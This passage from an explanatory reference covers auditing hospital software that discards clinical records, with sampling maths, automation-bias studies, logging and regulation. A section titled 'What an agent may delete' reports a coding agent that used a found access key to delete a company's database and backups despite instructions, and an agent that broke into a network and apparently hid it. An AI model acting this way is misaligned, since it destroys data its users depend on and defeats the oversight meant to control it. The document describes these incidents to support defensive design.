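If doctors had not biopsied anyone with a normal scan, the scan would have appeared to catch 50 cancers out of 50. A hospital that reads only the records its software keeps would calculate the same perfect score, because it would not know about any relevant records the software had discarded.

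Scaling up corrects the bias, but the corrected sensitivity depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, it would be 77%, with one it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, where a single missed case would have cut the corrected sensitivity from 100% to 70%. In a study of heart scans that found 32 missed cases, a few more or fewer would have changed the result by only about three percentage points. Good software makes few misses, so a hospital has to check a great many discards before it can trust the corrected figure.

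The correction also assumes that the test result alone determined who got checked, but doctors order tests for patients who look ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks from heart tracings, explains that testing also depends on clinical information that the software never receives. If the supplier retrains the software on later diagnoses, it may learn that discarding an untested patient's record was correct, because that patient has no diagnosis on file.

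### Running the software in the background

Before launch, a hospital can run the software silently while staff keep reading every record, as five British hospital sites did for a year with chest X-ray software. The silent run has to be long because significant misses can be rare. That software missed something significant in about one of every 400 films it cleared, so a hospital that stopped after 300 cleared films would have had a nearly 50% chance of seeing no such miss. A silent run also cannot reveal findings that staff missed too, or changes in the software's performance after launch.

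Hospitals can repeat the exercise, as the East Yorkshire GPs do by receiving every letter for one week in every six months. However, a fault that started just after their checking week could continue unnoticed for almost six months. Reading a random one in 26 letters throughout the year would take about the same work and leave no gap between checks.

### Reading a random sample of discards

The most direct way to estimate how many discards were wrong is to read a random sample of them. If a share p of all discards were wrong, the chance that a random sample of n includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a hospital reads n discards and finds no wrong ones, it can be 95% confident that the share of wrong discards is below 3/n.

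Take the earlier example of 100,000 records, in which the software kept 1,980 relevant records and discarded 49,020 records in total. The table shows what the hospital could conclude from samples in which the auditor found nothing:

| Discards read, with no misses found | Most misses there could be | Lowest sensitivity there could be | Cost at £2 a record |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 490 | 80% | £600 |
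| 1,500 | 98 | 95% | £3,000 |
| 7,500 | 20 | 99% | £15,000 |

The software could have missed one relevant record in five even if an auditor read 300 discarded records and found no errors.

The 3/n rule slightly overstates the limit when the sample is a large part of the whole. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for a sample without misses. At 95% confidence, the formula lowers the limit for 7,500 records from 20 misses to 18.

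A sample of 7,500 is also unlikely to be clean unless the software misses fewer records than the 20 missed in the example. The sample would usually contain about three of those 20, and would contain none only 4% of the time. If the auditor found three, the best estimate of the total would be 20 misses, but there could be nearly 50.

Under the break-even calculation, this software could make only four misses. To confirm from one batch that it stayed within that limit, the auditor would have to read about 22,000 of the 49,020 discards and find no misses. If a batch was one month's work, the hospital could instead read about 3,000 discards a month, or 6%, for a year. This would give only an average for the year, and a fault that began in the eleventh month might barely change it.

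These limits are correct only if the auditor recognises every miss, which Tang and colleagues also assume in their method. If the auditor catches only 80% of the misses in the sample, the limits rise by a quarter, from 490 to about 610 for a sample of 300.

Lawyers use a similar check, called an elusion test. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of files for relevant documents. Software ranks the files, and lawyers read from the top until relevant ones become rare. They then read a random sample of the unread files to estimate how many relevant documents they missed.

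A low elusion rate can mislead lawyers as well as hospitals. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 documents are relevant, and the lawyers find 500 of those but leave 95,000 documents unread. The elusion rate is about 0.5%, and a sample of 300 unread documents would contain no relevant ones about one time in five, even though the search missed half of the relevant documents. The lawyers therefore need to compare the estimated number of missed documents with the number they found. Hospitals need a stricter standard than most lawsuits do, because several documents in a lawsuit may show the same fact, while a patient may have only one letter that mentions a possible cancer.

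### Sampling more heavily near the cut-off

Misses are usually more common among records that scored just below the cut-off, so an auditor can read more of those. Tang and colleagues describe a way to do this without biasing the estimate of total misses. The auditor divides the discards into bands by score and reads a random pilot sample to learn roughly how common misses are in each band. The auditor then reads more from the bands that contribute most to the estimate's uncertainty. When estimating the total, the auditor gives more weight to misses from bands where they read a smaller share of the records.

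The Californian mammograms show how much this might help. The table divides the 41,127 that fell below the cautious cut-off into three bands and applies the formula that Tang and colleagues use to a budget of 1,000 readings:

| Score | Mammograms | Cancers within a year | Share of 1,000 readings if random | Share if weighted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.02 | 11,287 | 3 | 274 | 137 |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | 22,279 | 28 | 542 | 588 |
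| 0.04 to 0.05 | 7,561 | 18 | 184 | 275 |

The weighted sample would be about as precise as a random sample of 1,120, a modest gain. Tang and colleagues likewise found in simulations that weighting helped when misses clustered in some bands and made little difference when the score predicted misses poorly. The Californian figures also depend on knowing who had cancer. A pilot sample of 300 of these mammograms would usually contain no cancers, so a hospital would have to choose its weights from older data.

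Weighting is more useful for finding patients than for counting misses. In the band nearest the cut-off, one mammogram in 420 came from a woman with cancer, compared with one in about 3,800 in the lowest band. But an auditor should never skip the lowest band, because software that matched a letter to the wrong patient or received only half a scan might give the record a very low score with no sign of uncertainty.

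Fixed rules produce no score, so the auditor would have to divide the discards by type of letter or by sender. A second model could also read the discards. INFORMS's *Digital First Responder* (2026) proposes regularly running several language models on a sample of triage decisions and sending the cases they disagree on to clinicians. Models could check far more records than people can read, but they may all miss the same errors, so people would still need to read a random sample of the discards on which every model agreed.

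### Linking discards to later diagnoses

A hospital can also find wrong discards by matching discarded records with later admissions, cancer registrations and deaths. A clinician then rereads the discarded records of patients who became ill. Like the Welsh follow-up of machine-cleared smears, this can reveal misses that an auditor would also have overlooked.

The hospital needs a comparison group, as the Welsh researchers had, because some patients would have fallen ill anyway. The Welsh follow-up took three years, and a hospital that relied only on such slow evidence could repeat a fault thousands of times before finding it. Some outcomes appear much sooner. If software closes a patient's message as self-care and the patient goes to an emergency department within a week, someone can read the message the day after the visit.

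Verification bias can arise again here, because a patient whose scan was read as normal is less likely to have the test that would show the disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had angiography, the most reliable test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later evidence of a clot. Checking patients with negative results less rigorously tends to make a test look more accurate than it is.

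Linkage also misses harm that leads to no new diagnosis, such as months of avoidable pain, and it misses patients who moved away or went to another hospital.

### Planting test records

Staff can insert invented records that should be kept and check whether the software keeps them. In Spokane, sending a test order to every location on the drop-down list would have revealed the unknown queue before any patient depended on it. Invented records test the whole route, including the connections between systems, whereas a sample of discards contains only records that reached the software.

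Planted records also let hospitals check sensitivity with a smaller sample, because every planted record is relevant. If the software keeps all 300, then by the 3/n rule it keeps at least 99% of such records. The same assurance from random discards took a sample of 7,500 with no wrong discards. But the result applies only to records like the planted ones, and staff will plant only the problems they have thought of. Suppliers could also tune their software to pass, so hospitals need to keep changing the test set. Staff must label the invented patients so that nobody books them an appointment, without letting the software use the label.

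Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors centre at the American hospital group MedStar Health, says the group is working towards recurring tests of its AI tools. He compares them to an existing evaluation of hospitals' decision-support software, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026).

### Reports from staff and patients

MedStar's staff can already mark an incident report as possibly involving AI. Ratwani calls this "a weak solution", because staff may notice a problem without connecting it to the software. Duke Health is adding a similar mark to its reports, and clinicians who understand AI help review them. Duke also has a separate inbox for problems that don't affect safety. AHRQ, the US healthcare quality agency, advises hospitals to add AI categories to their reporting systems and define what counts as an AI-related safety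 event.

These measures help most when the software produces something staff can see, such as a false statement in a note. A GP whose software has filed a letter unread sees nothing. If the patient later comes in sicker, the GP may report a late diagnosis without knowing the letter existed.

Patients also have difficulty noticing a wrong discard. The London man whose notes wrongly said he had diabetes found out because the error led to a screening invitation. At a blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through his records with him, Fortune (2025) reported. If he had really had diabetes and software had discarded the letter saying so, he would have received no invitation to alert him to the error. Patients who can see incoming hospital letters in an app have a better chance of noticing that nobody has acted on one.

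Reports can also help warn other hospitals. In August, ECRI (2026) opened its reporting network to AI errors and asked for near misses as well as errors that had reached patients. The network is free and confidential. ECRI's staff investigate each report, tell the person who sent it what they found, and issue public hazard reports if they identify a risk.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly in charge of quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and provides little evidence about discards, since the tools respondents encountered most often write notes from conversations. But the share who were unsure suggests that many hospitals cannot tell when their AI is wrong.

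According to ECRI, no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce incorrect output or how often that output reaches a patient. This gap may partly close, because in December 2026 ECRI (2026) announced a contract with the FDA to analyse twelve months of data on AI devices in American hospitals and publish the results. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. The contract covers medical devices, so it may not include office software that files letters. In Britain, staff can report patient safety incidents to NHS England and faulty medical devices to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, but only if someone notices the problem.

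### Making a discard reversible

A hospital can undo a wrong discard only if the record still exists. Software should move discards to an archive that staff can search by patient, rather than delete them. Retention law sets a minimum period for keeping many clinical records, and the hospital should also keep discards for longer than its slowest check takes to find an error. A hospital that audits its discards every six months but deletes them after three will have lost half of them by each audit.

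The hospital also needs a log of every discard. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard called MedLog, which creates an entry each time a person or program uses an AI model. Each entry has nine fields. For a letter that software filed unread, they would include the time, the model's version, the program that called the model, the patient, the text the model received, and the model's score and decision. Later messages can add what happened to the patient and any comments from staff. The software creates the entry before the model answers, so an entry exists even if the model crashes.

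Staff at a hospital in Bern used MedLog for 114 days to monitor software that predicts when intensive care patients will deteriorate. The log showed that the software predicted a lower risk the longer a patient had gone without a laboratory test, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Doctors could not have seen this fault at the bedside. Noori and colleagues also found that doctors ordered more tests after an alert. These two effects could reinforce each other, because a patient who triggers no alert may have fewer tests, which lowers the predicted risk and makes an alert even less likely.

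The hospital also used the log to decide which alerts to suppress. Doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and 16.5% of all alarms in the log came in the first hour. These early alarms were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated, so the hospital stopped sending doctors alerts from that hour. Patient outcomes are a better basis for hiding alerts than a record of which ones doctors dismissed. But only 212 patients took part, and some first-hour alarms may have been useful, so the hospital would need to keep checking the alerts it hides.

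Large logs are feasible. A New York hospital system's pilot produced 2.9 million entries about 791,319 patients in eight months. To save space, MedLog lets hospitals record the model's detailed workings for only a sample of cases. Every discarded record should still get a basic entry, because a look-back review can't find all the affected patients from an incomplete list.

A log or a queue protects patients only if someone looks at it, as the orders lost in Spokane showed. Staff should be able to see any list of unprocessed or undeliverable records, and one named person, with a deputy for holidays, should have to clear it each day. The software should also alert the sender if it discards a record that requires action, but not for all 49,020 discards, because that many alerts would go unread.

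Finally, staff need a way to switch the software off. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reported that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged buyers to settle in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. Buyers also need to settle who will read the records afterwards. Switching off would add about eight hours of reading a week for the hospital that clears 20,000 chest X-rays a year. A GP practice that files 70% of its letters unread would have more than three times as many to read. If it had cut its staff because there were fewer letters to read, it might leave faulty software running because nobody could do the work.

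### What an agent may delete

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI agent deleting clinical records. Bettelheim (2026) says in *Health care's emerging risk* that agents could remove information or change doctors' orders if hospitals give them broad access. He cites a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 28% said their organisation was using agents and another 44% said theirs was testing them. A digital security company, which has an interest in the problem, commissioned the survey. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because agents are new to hospitals and a hospital might not notice or publicise a deletion.

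The closest case comes from car rental, where in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, an American company whose software handles bookings for rental businesses. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) quoted the company's founder, Jer Crane, as saying the deletion took nine seconds. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a mismatch in its login details during a routine task, found an access key stored elsewhere, and used it to delete the database and the backups. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported that the system required no confirmation and did not limit what the key could do.

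Rental staff could not match arriving customers with their bookings. PocketOS at first recovered only part of the data, from a backup. It was lucky that its hosting company, Railway, could later restore the data. Railway's founder said this took about 30 minutes once engineers began work, according to TechRound. PocketOS's customers also noticed the loss at once, whereas a hospital might not notice that an agent had deleted a few hundred old letters.

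The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands without approval, and Crane concluded that such instructions are only advice. A hospital should enforce the limit in the record system itself. An agent could have permission to mark a letter for discard but not to delete it. A separate program could then delete the marked letters after the waiting period, once a person had approved the batch. Backups should be stored where the agent's access keys do not work. Sean Kelly, an emergency physician and executive at the company behind the survey, suggests giving agents credentials that allow one task for a limited time.

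The agent should not be able to edit its own log either. Bettelheim cites a Cloud Security Alliance report that an OpenAI agent broke into part of an Australian government network in the summer of 2026 and appeared to try to conceal what it had done. In MedLog, software can add messages through a write-only connection. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent produced a fluent explanation of the rules it had broken. Investigators still need a log made at the time, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, on request, and it may not match what led to the action.

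### The steps of a look-back review

Suppose the hospital that clears 20,000 films a year discovers at the end of May that its software has been clearing abnormal films from one portable X-ray machine. A look-back review could go as follows.

1. Stop the software from clearing films from that machine, suspend all deletion, and save the logs and a copy of the software version in use.

2. Find out when the fault began and list every film it could have affected. If the log shows that it began with an update on 1 March, the software has cleared about 5,000 films since then. If 1,000 came from the portable machine, rereading them at 75 seconds each takes about 21 hours. Without a log of which machine took each film, the hospital would have to reread all 5,000, which takes about 104 hours.

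3. Test whether the list is complete by reading a random 300 of the other 4,000 films. If none is a miss, there are probably no more than about 40 misses among them. If some are, the fault may be wider than the hospital thought.

4. Start with the patients most likely to be in danger, but read the whole list. Most of the potential harm cases in the NHS backlog came from letters that reviewers had classed as low priority.

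5. Have a radiologist read each film without the software's answer, and have a clinician compare any finding with the patient's current notes. Someone may already have treated the problem. Mixing in films from unaffected patients makes it harder for the radiologist to guess which ones the software got wrong.

6. Contact patients who still need care as soon as the clinician identifies them. Deciding whether the delay harmed them can take months and should not hold up treatment.

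7. Record an answer for every film, and chase the missing ones. NHS England's assumption that silent GPs had found no harm left 102,000 letters without a confirmed review.

8. Decide which patients came to harm, tell them what happened, and report the fault to the supplier and the relevant safety bodies so that other hospitals can check their own films.

9. Run the repaired software on the films it missed before switching it back on. The supplier will have fixed it with those films in mind, so the hospital should also plant new test films and read a larger random sample of discards for the next few months.

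## Does human review catch what the software misses?

In a look-back review, the radiologist rereads each film without the software's answer, because people who have seen the answer tend to agree with it. Accepting a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation in settings such as aviation has led people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the system failed to flag. Overlooked problems matter more when software discards records, because the reviewer gets no warning to look more closely.

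### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

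| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. A wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the percentages directly to practice, because no radiologist was using a real product.

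A newer British study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), does include readings without AI. Ten NHS readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that Lunit had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers (about ten) when reading alone and 39% (five or six) with Lunit's output on the screen. Eye-tracking showed that readers also moved their gaze around these images slightly less often when using Lunit.

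A hospital should therefore not assume that a person checking for its software's misses will do as well as when working alone. But automation bias may not explain the whole drop. The readers also correctly cleared more of the healthy women whom Lunit had wrongly flagged, 39% compared with 21% before. Both results would follow if the readers had simply become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round.

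The test was also artificial, since Lunit missed 14 of the 40 cancers in it. Hall (2026) writes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little practice with the software. But practice might not help. Hall quotes an editorial by Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, who warns that experienced radiologists used to a reliable system might not notice if its performance changed after an update.

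Experience may help reviewers more with the software's false alarms than with the findings it misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of those scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when they saw the false mark. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. An expert can check a marked spot and dismiss it, but when the software misses something, there is no mark to check.

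### Rare targets and long sessions

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare, according to Wolfe, a professor at Harvard Medical School quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Someone who almost never finds anything may stop searching sooner or want stronger evidence before reporting a finding.

Software that removes normal images could therefore help radiologists with the rest, but perhaps not much. Wolfe points out that if 0.4% of screened women have cancer, removing half of the mammograms raises the share only to 0.8% among those left. He suggests that radiologists' beliefs about how common cancer is may matter too.

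The effect is a bigger problem for anyone checking discards. In the earlier example of 100,000 records, the software missed 20 relevant records among 49,020 discards, so an auditor would read about 2,450 records for every relevant one. Attention also fades during long, monotonous tasks. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more jumps after the first half-hour.

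A hospital can keep audit sessions short and plant records it knows are relevant among those the software discarded. Planting them makes relevant records less rare and lets the hospital estimate how many the auditor overlooks. If the auditor finds 16 of 20 planted records, the auditor probably also overlooks about a fifth of the relevant records the software wrongly discarded, at least if those are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

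### Faulty advice from language models

Training doctors to question AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

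Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some faulty ones scored 73.3%. If the faulty recommendations lowered scores only on the three cases they concerned, the drop on those cases was about twice as large. Some of the gap reflects the loss of good advice, because the comparison group received correct recommendations rather than none.

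People also accept software's answers more readily when those answers are hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. That makes omissions from summaries a particular problem.

Clinicians also have to check the work of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft a note for the clinician to correct and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. No clinician had edited these notes, so the study shows how many errors are left for reviewers to find. It did not measure how many of them reviewers catch.

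Other studies give little evidence of how many errors reviewers catch. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edit most AI-drafted notes before signing them, and some said they restore missing details. An edit shows that someone opened the note, but not what share of its errors they found. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training junior doctors to use scribes, says that human review works only if the reviewer is competent and the review happens, and finds that published evidence establishes neither.

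### What the check did in the diabetes case

In the case of the London man wrongly invited to diabetic eye screening, a reviewer found the error but failed to stop it. Nolan reports that Annie, a tool made by Anima Health, generated the summary in the man's notes. Besides the false diagnoses, the summary contained invented chest pain and a list of drugs with doses.

The reviewer was a medical summariser, who condenses documents for patients' notes. According to Matthew Noble, the NHS representative, the summariser was distracted and saved the wrong version. His is the only public account of this step. If he is right, the practice's system allowed a draft into the record after a reviewer had found errors in it. If the system had blocked the draft once an error was flagged, the distraction would have left the man with no summary rather than a false one.

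The nurse who later questioned the diagnosis could ask the man in person whether he was diabetic, whereas the summariser worked only from documents.

The summary also left out the tonsillitis, but no invitation alerted him to that. Patients do sometimes notice omissions, though. Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, says patients are often the ones who spot scribes' errors, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. One summary Healthwatch collected left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

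### What reviewers catch

Reviewers catch serious errors, often because they have information the software lacks. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, who was helping in an emergency department when the software flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital's protocol then required giving her fluids through a drip. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, realised that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead.

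This account comes from Hart, and the hospital would not comment on the case. It also shows how easily human review can fail, because the charge nurse followed the alert and the doctor was nearby only by chance.

Some errors are so strange that any attentive reader would notice them. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking cardiologists describe a scribe that transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as the Dutch for "plant care". After a heart patient talked about their cancer history, the scribe drafted the advice "continue chemotherapy". A cardiologist who had been in the room knew nobody had given that advice.

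Human review also removes many ordinary errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors often leave a wrong word on the page. Omissions may be particularly hard to identify, according to the same paper.

A trial with pathologists found very little harm from automation bias. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in 0.6% of observations, and only 0.2% met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. But those are percentages of all observations, including those in which the AI was right and there was no error to catch. If the AI was wrong in 2% of all observations, for example, the pathologists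 would have adopted a tenth of its errors. The trial is good evidence that an accurate tool rarely makes pathologists less accurate, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes.

### Four ways to use a reviewer's time

A hospital can have people approve every output, read only the records the software keeps, read every record without seeing the software's output, or audit a sample of the discarded records. Multiplying the first example in this reference by ten gives a rough comparison of these options. Suppose 10,000 X-rays arrive, and the software keeps 2,350 and discards 7,650, 50 of which are relevant.

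The table uses the times that Abboud, the Chicago radiologist, gave for his own work: 45 seconds to check a film with the software's output and 75 seconds to read one without it. It also assumes that reviewers catch 39% of the software's misses when they can see its output and 71% when they can't, as in Taib and colleagues' study. Those rates come from an artificial test using mammograms, so the table's results are only an illustration.

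| Arrangement | Hours of reading | Misses caught, of 50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approve every output | 125 | 20 |
| Read only what the software passes on | 49 | 0 |
| Read everything blind | 208 | 36 |
| Read what it passes on, and audit 5% of discards blind | 57 | 2 |

If a person must approve every output, each discarded record has some chance of being recovered, and the reviewer can notice gross faults such as a run of blank images. But this review takes much of the time the software was meant to save, and it fails when reviewers come to trust the software or have so many records to approve that they stop looking at them.

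It costs the least to have people read only the records that the software passes on, but they then cannot recover a record that it wrongly discarded with high confidence. Many systems try to reduce this risk through deferral, which sends a record to a person when the software's confidence is low. Deferral works only if confidence is low for the records that the software would get wrong.

Deferral can also change how people judge the cases they receive. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 American clinicians and written cases of real patients who were struggling to breathe. An AI model predicted whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and the clinicians decided which of the three to treat. One group saw all the predictions, while the other saw the message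 "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

| Clinicians' decisions where the AI was wrong | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions stopped clinicians from overtreating patients, but they still left more patients untreated than they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the software showed no prediction for a disease, some clinicians assumed the patient didn't have it. This effect was almost absent in clinicians who had used such tools before, though the researchers did not design the study to compare the groups. Clinicians also always reviewed the cases without AI first, so tiredness may partly explain the difference.

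The software in this study deferred on every prediction it would have got wrong, because the researchers already knew the diagnoses. Software in actual use would show clinicians some wrong predictions. On the other hand, the clinicians in the study saw predictions for some diseases alongside the deferrals. If the software deferred on the whole patient, they might be less inclined to take a missing prediction as reassurance.

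Blind reading protects the reviewer's independence, so it catches the most. The hospital can compare the reviewer's verdict with the software's and keep any record that either one considered relevant. But blind reading saves no reading time, someone has to settle the disagreements, and it still misses findings that both overlook. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends a version for one reader, in which the radiologist forms an opinion before opening the AI's output and writes down every disagreement. A busy radiologist could easily skip the first step, so the software should hide its answer until the radiologist has entered one.

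Auditing a sample takes little time but directly helps very few patients. In the example, each extra hour of auditing finds about as many misses as an extra hour of blind reading. An audit is mainly useful because it can reveal a fault that the hospital can then fix for everyone. It fails if the fault is too rare to appear in the sample or if the auditor overlooks it.

### A second model as checker

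A hospital could use a second model to check the records that the first one discards. Suppose that each model misses 10% of relevant records. If their errors are unrelated, the second will also miss 10% of the records that the first missed, so together they will miss only 1%. But if the second misses 80% of the records that the first missed, together they will miss 8%, and the hospital will be paying for two models that do only slightly better than one. A supplier may advertise the second model's overall accuracy, but the hospital needs to know how often it catches the first model's misses.

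Two models can make the same errors because they learned from similar data or read the same incomplete message. Their instructions can also give them the same blind spot. For example, a prompt printed in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tells a model to look at everything in a note that is worded differently from the transcript. A model that follows this prompt closely will examine what the note includes and pay little attention to what it leaves out.

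Fox and colleagues measured how much different parts of their checking process mattered. Two models from different companies checked candidate errors, and a third settled disagreements. The stricter model alone confirmed errors in 27.8% of a sample of notes, and adding the others raised this by only one percentage point. Replacing the strict instructions with lenient ones raised the share of candidate errors confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. All the candidates came from one model, so the others could not add errors it had missed.

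Models from different families can help a human reviewer decide when to doubt an AI's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, half of it wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average accuracy rating given by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true gain could be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The trial did not test whether three similar models would have done as well, or which of the two aids helped.

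### Is nominal review worse than none?

Review is nominal if someone has to approve the software's output but lacks the time, training or authority to reject it. This is arguably worse than no review, because the reviewer takes the blame while patients face the same risk. The hospital may also feel safe enough to skip audits. In the diabetes case, Noble called the false entry a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS worker told Fortune that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" if AI produces completely inaccurate summaries.

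Genuine review can also become a formality over time. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at the American health group Kaiser Permanente, told HealthDay (2026) that he spends time correcting an AI scribe's notes. He worries that managers will expect the scribe to save time and schedule more patients, leaving him less time for corrections. Kaiser Permanente says it does not require clinicians to use AI.

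Nominal review also takes time that would be better used to audit a random sample of discards. In the X-ray example, someone who spent ten seconds approving each of the 7,650 discards would need about 21 hours. In that time, a radiologist could properly read about 1,020 randomly chosen discards, at 75 seconds each. The sample would include about seven of the 50 misses, and at the 71% rate the radiologist would catch about five. The person approving every discard would need to catch more than a tenth of the misses to help more patients than the audit, which would also give the hospital an estimate of its miss rate.

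The argument for keeping even imperfect review is that people notice failures nobody thought to test for. A developer probably wouldn't test whether a cardiology scribe recommends chemotherapy, but a cardiologist would quickly see that this was wrong. According to Halamka and Cerrato in *Are We Deploying AI Algorithms Without Appropriate Oversight?*, Mayo Clinic does not let complex AI tools that could affect urgent or critical decisions operate without review by qualified staff. Even in Taib and colleagues' test, readers who saw Lunit's output still caught 39% of the cancers it had missed, all of which would have gone undetected if the software had cleared those mammograms without a reader.

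That 39% came from specialists who were looking at the images and knew that researchers were testing them, so it does not show what a clerk would catch while approving hundreds of letters an hour. No study described here compares nominal review with no review. Whether nominal review is worse probably depends on how the hospital uses it. If the hospital stops auditing because a person signs everything, patients may well be less safe than with an audit and no signature.

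The case for imperfect review is also stronger for notes and alerts than for items the software discards. The cardiologist could see the advice to continue chemotherapy on the page, and Hart had a patient in front of him. A reviewer who approves a list of letters marked "file" may see only the sender and the date, so a letter about a possible cancer would look like the others.

A hospital can test whether its reviewers are really checking the software's discards by planting incorrect ones in the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. It should also record how often they overrule the software on real records. If they have approved 10,000 discards in a row, either the software is extremely accurate or nobody is reading the records, and the results from the planted discards will show which explanation is right.

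## What do regulators require before human review may be removed?

Before a hospital lets its software discard records without a person's approval, it has to check that this is allowed. That depends more on the kind of record and what the supplier says the software is for than on how accurate the software is. Regulators are fairly strict about software that reads scans and much less strict about software that files letters.

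Laboratories have the clearest rules. ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, allows software to release results without human review. The laboratory must define and approve the release criteria, test them before use and after every change, and be able to suspend automatic release quickly. GP practices have no equivalent standard for their incoming correspondence.

### A scan in the United States

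Most software that sorts scans in the United States belongs to a device class that the FDA created in February 2018 and later added to its regulations (FDA, 2020). According to the regulation's text on FindLaw, such software alerts clinicians to an urgent image and "does not remove cases from a reading queue". Under the FDA's *Product Classification*, the software may pass on only the triage and the alert from its analysis, so it can't report to a radiologist that a scan is normal.

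Each clearance repeats these limits. FDA (2023) cleared a product from Annalise, whose chest X-ray software ran silently at the five NHS sites, to flag four kinds of bleeding on brain CT scans. The product's results are not intended "to rule out specific findings, or otherwise preclude clinical assessment". It can raise a scan's existing priority but never lower it.

The limits matter because software can be accurate enough to reorder a list and still miss too much to clear scans without a human reading them. In Annalise's tests on scans with thicker slices, its software caught 82.4% of bleeds between the skull and the brain. If a hospital stopped reading the scans the software didn't flag, more than one in six of those bleeds could be missed, unless something else on the scan triggered an alert.

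A company that wants its software to clear scans needs a different authorisation, with evidence for that use. The FDA has granted this kind of authorisation to AutoPap for cervical smears and to IDx-DR for retinal photographs.

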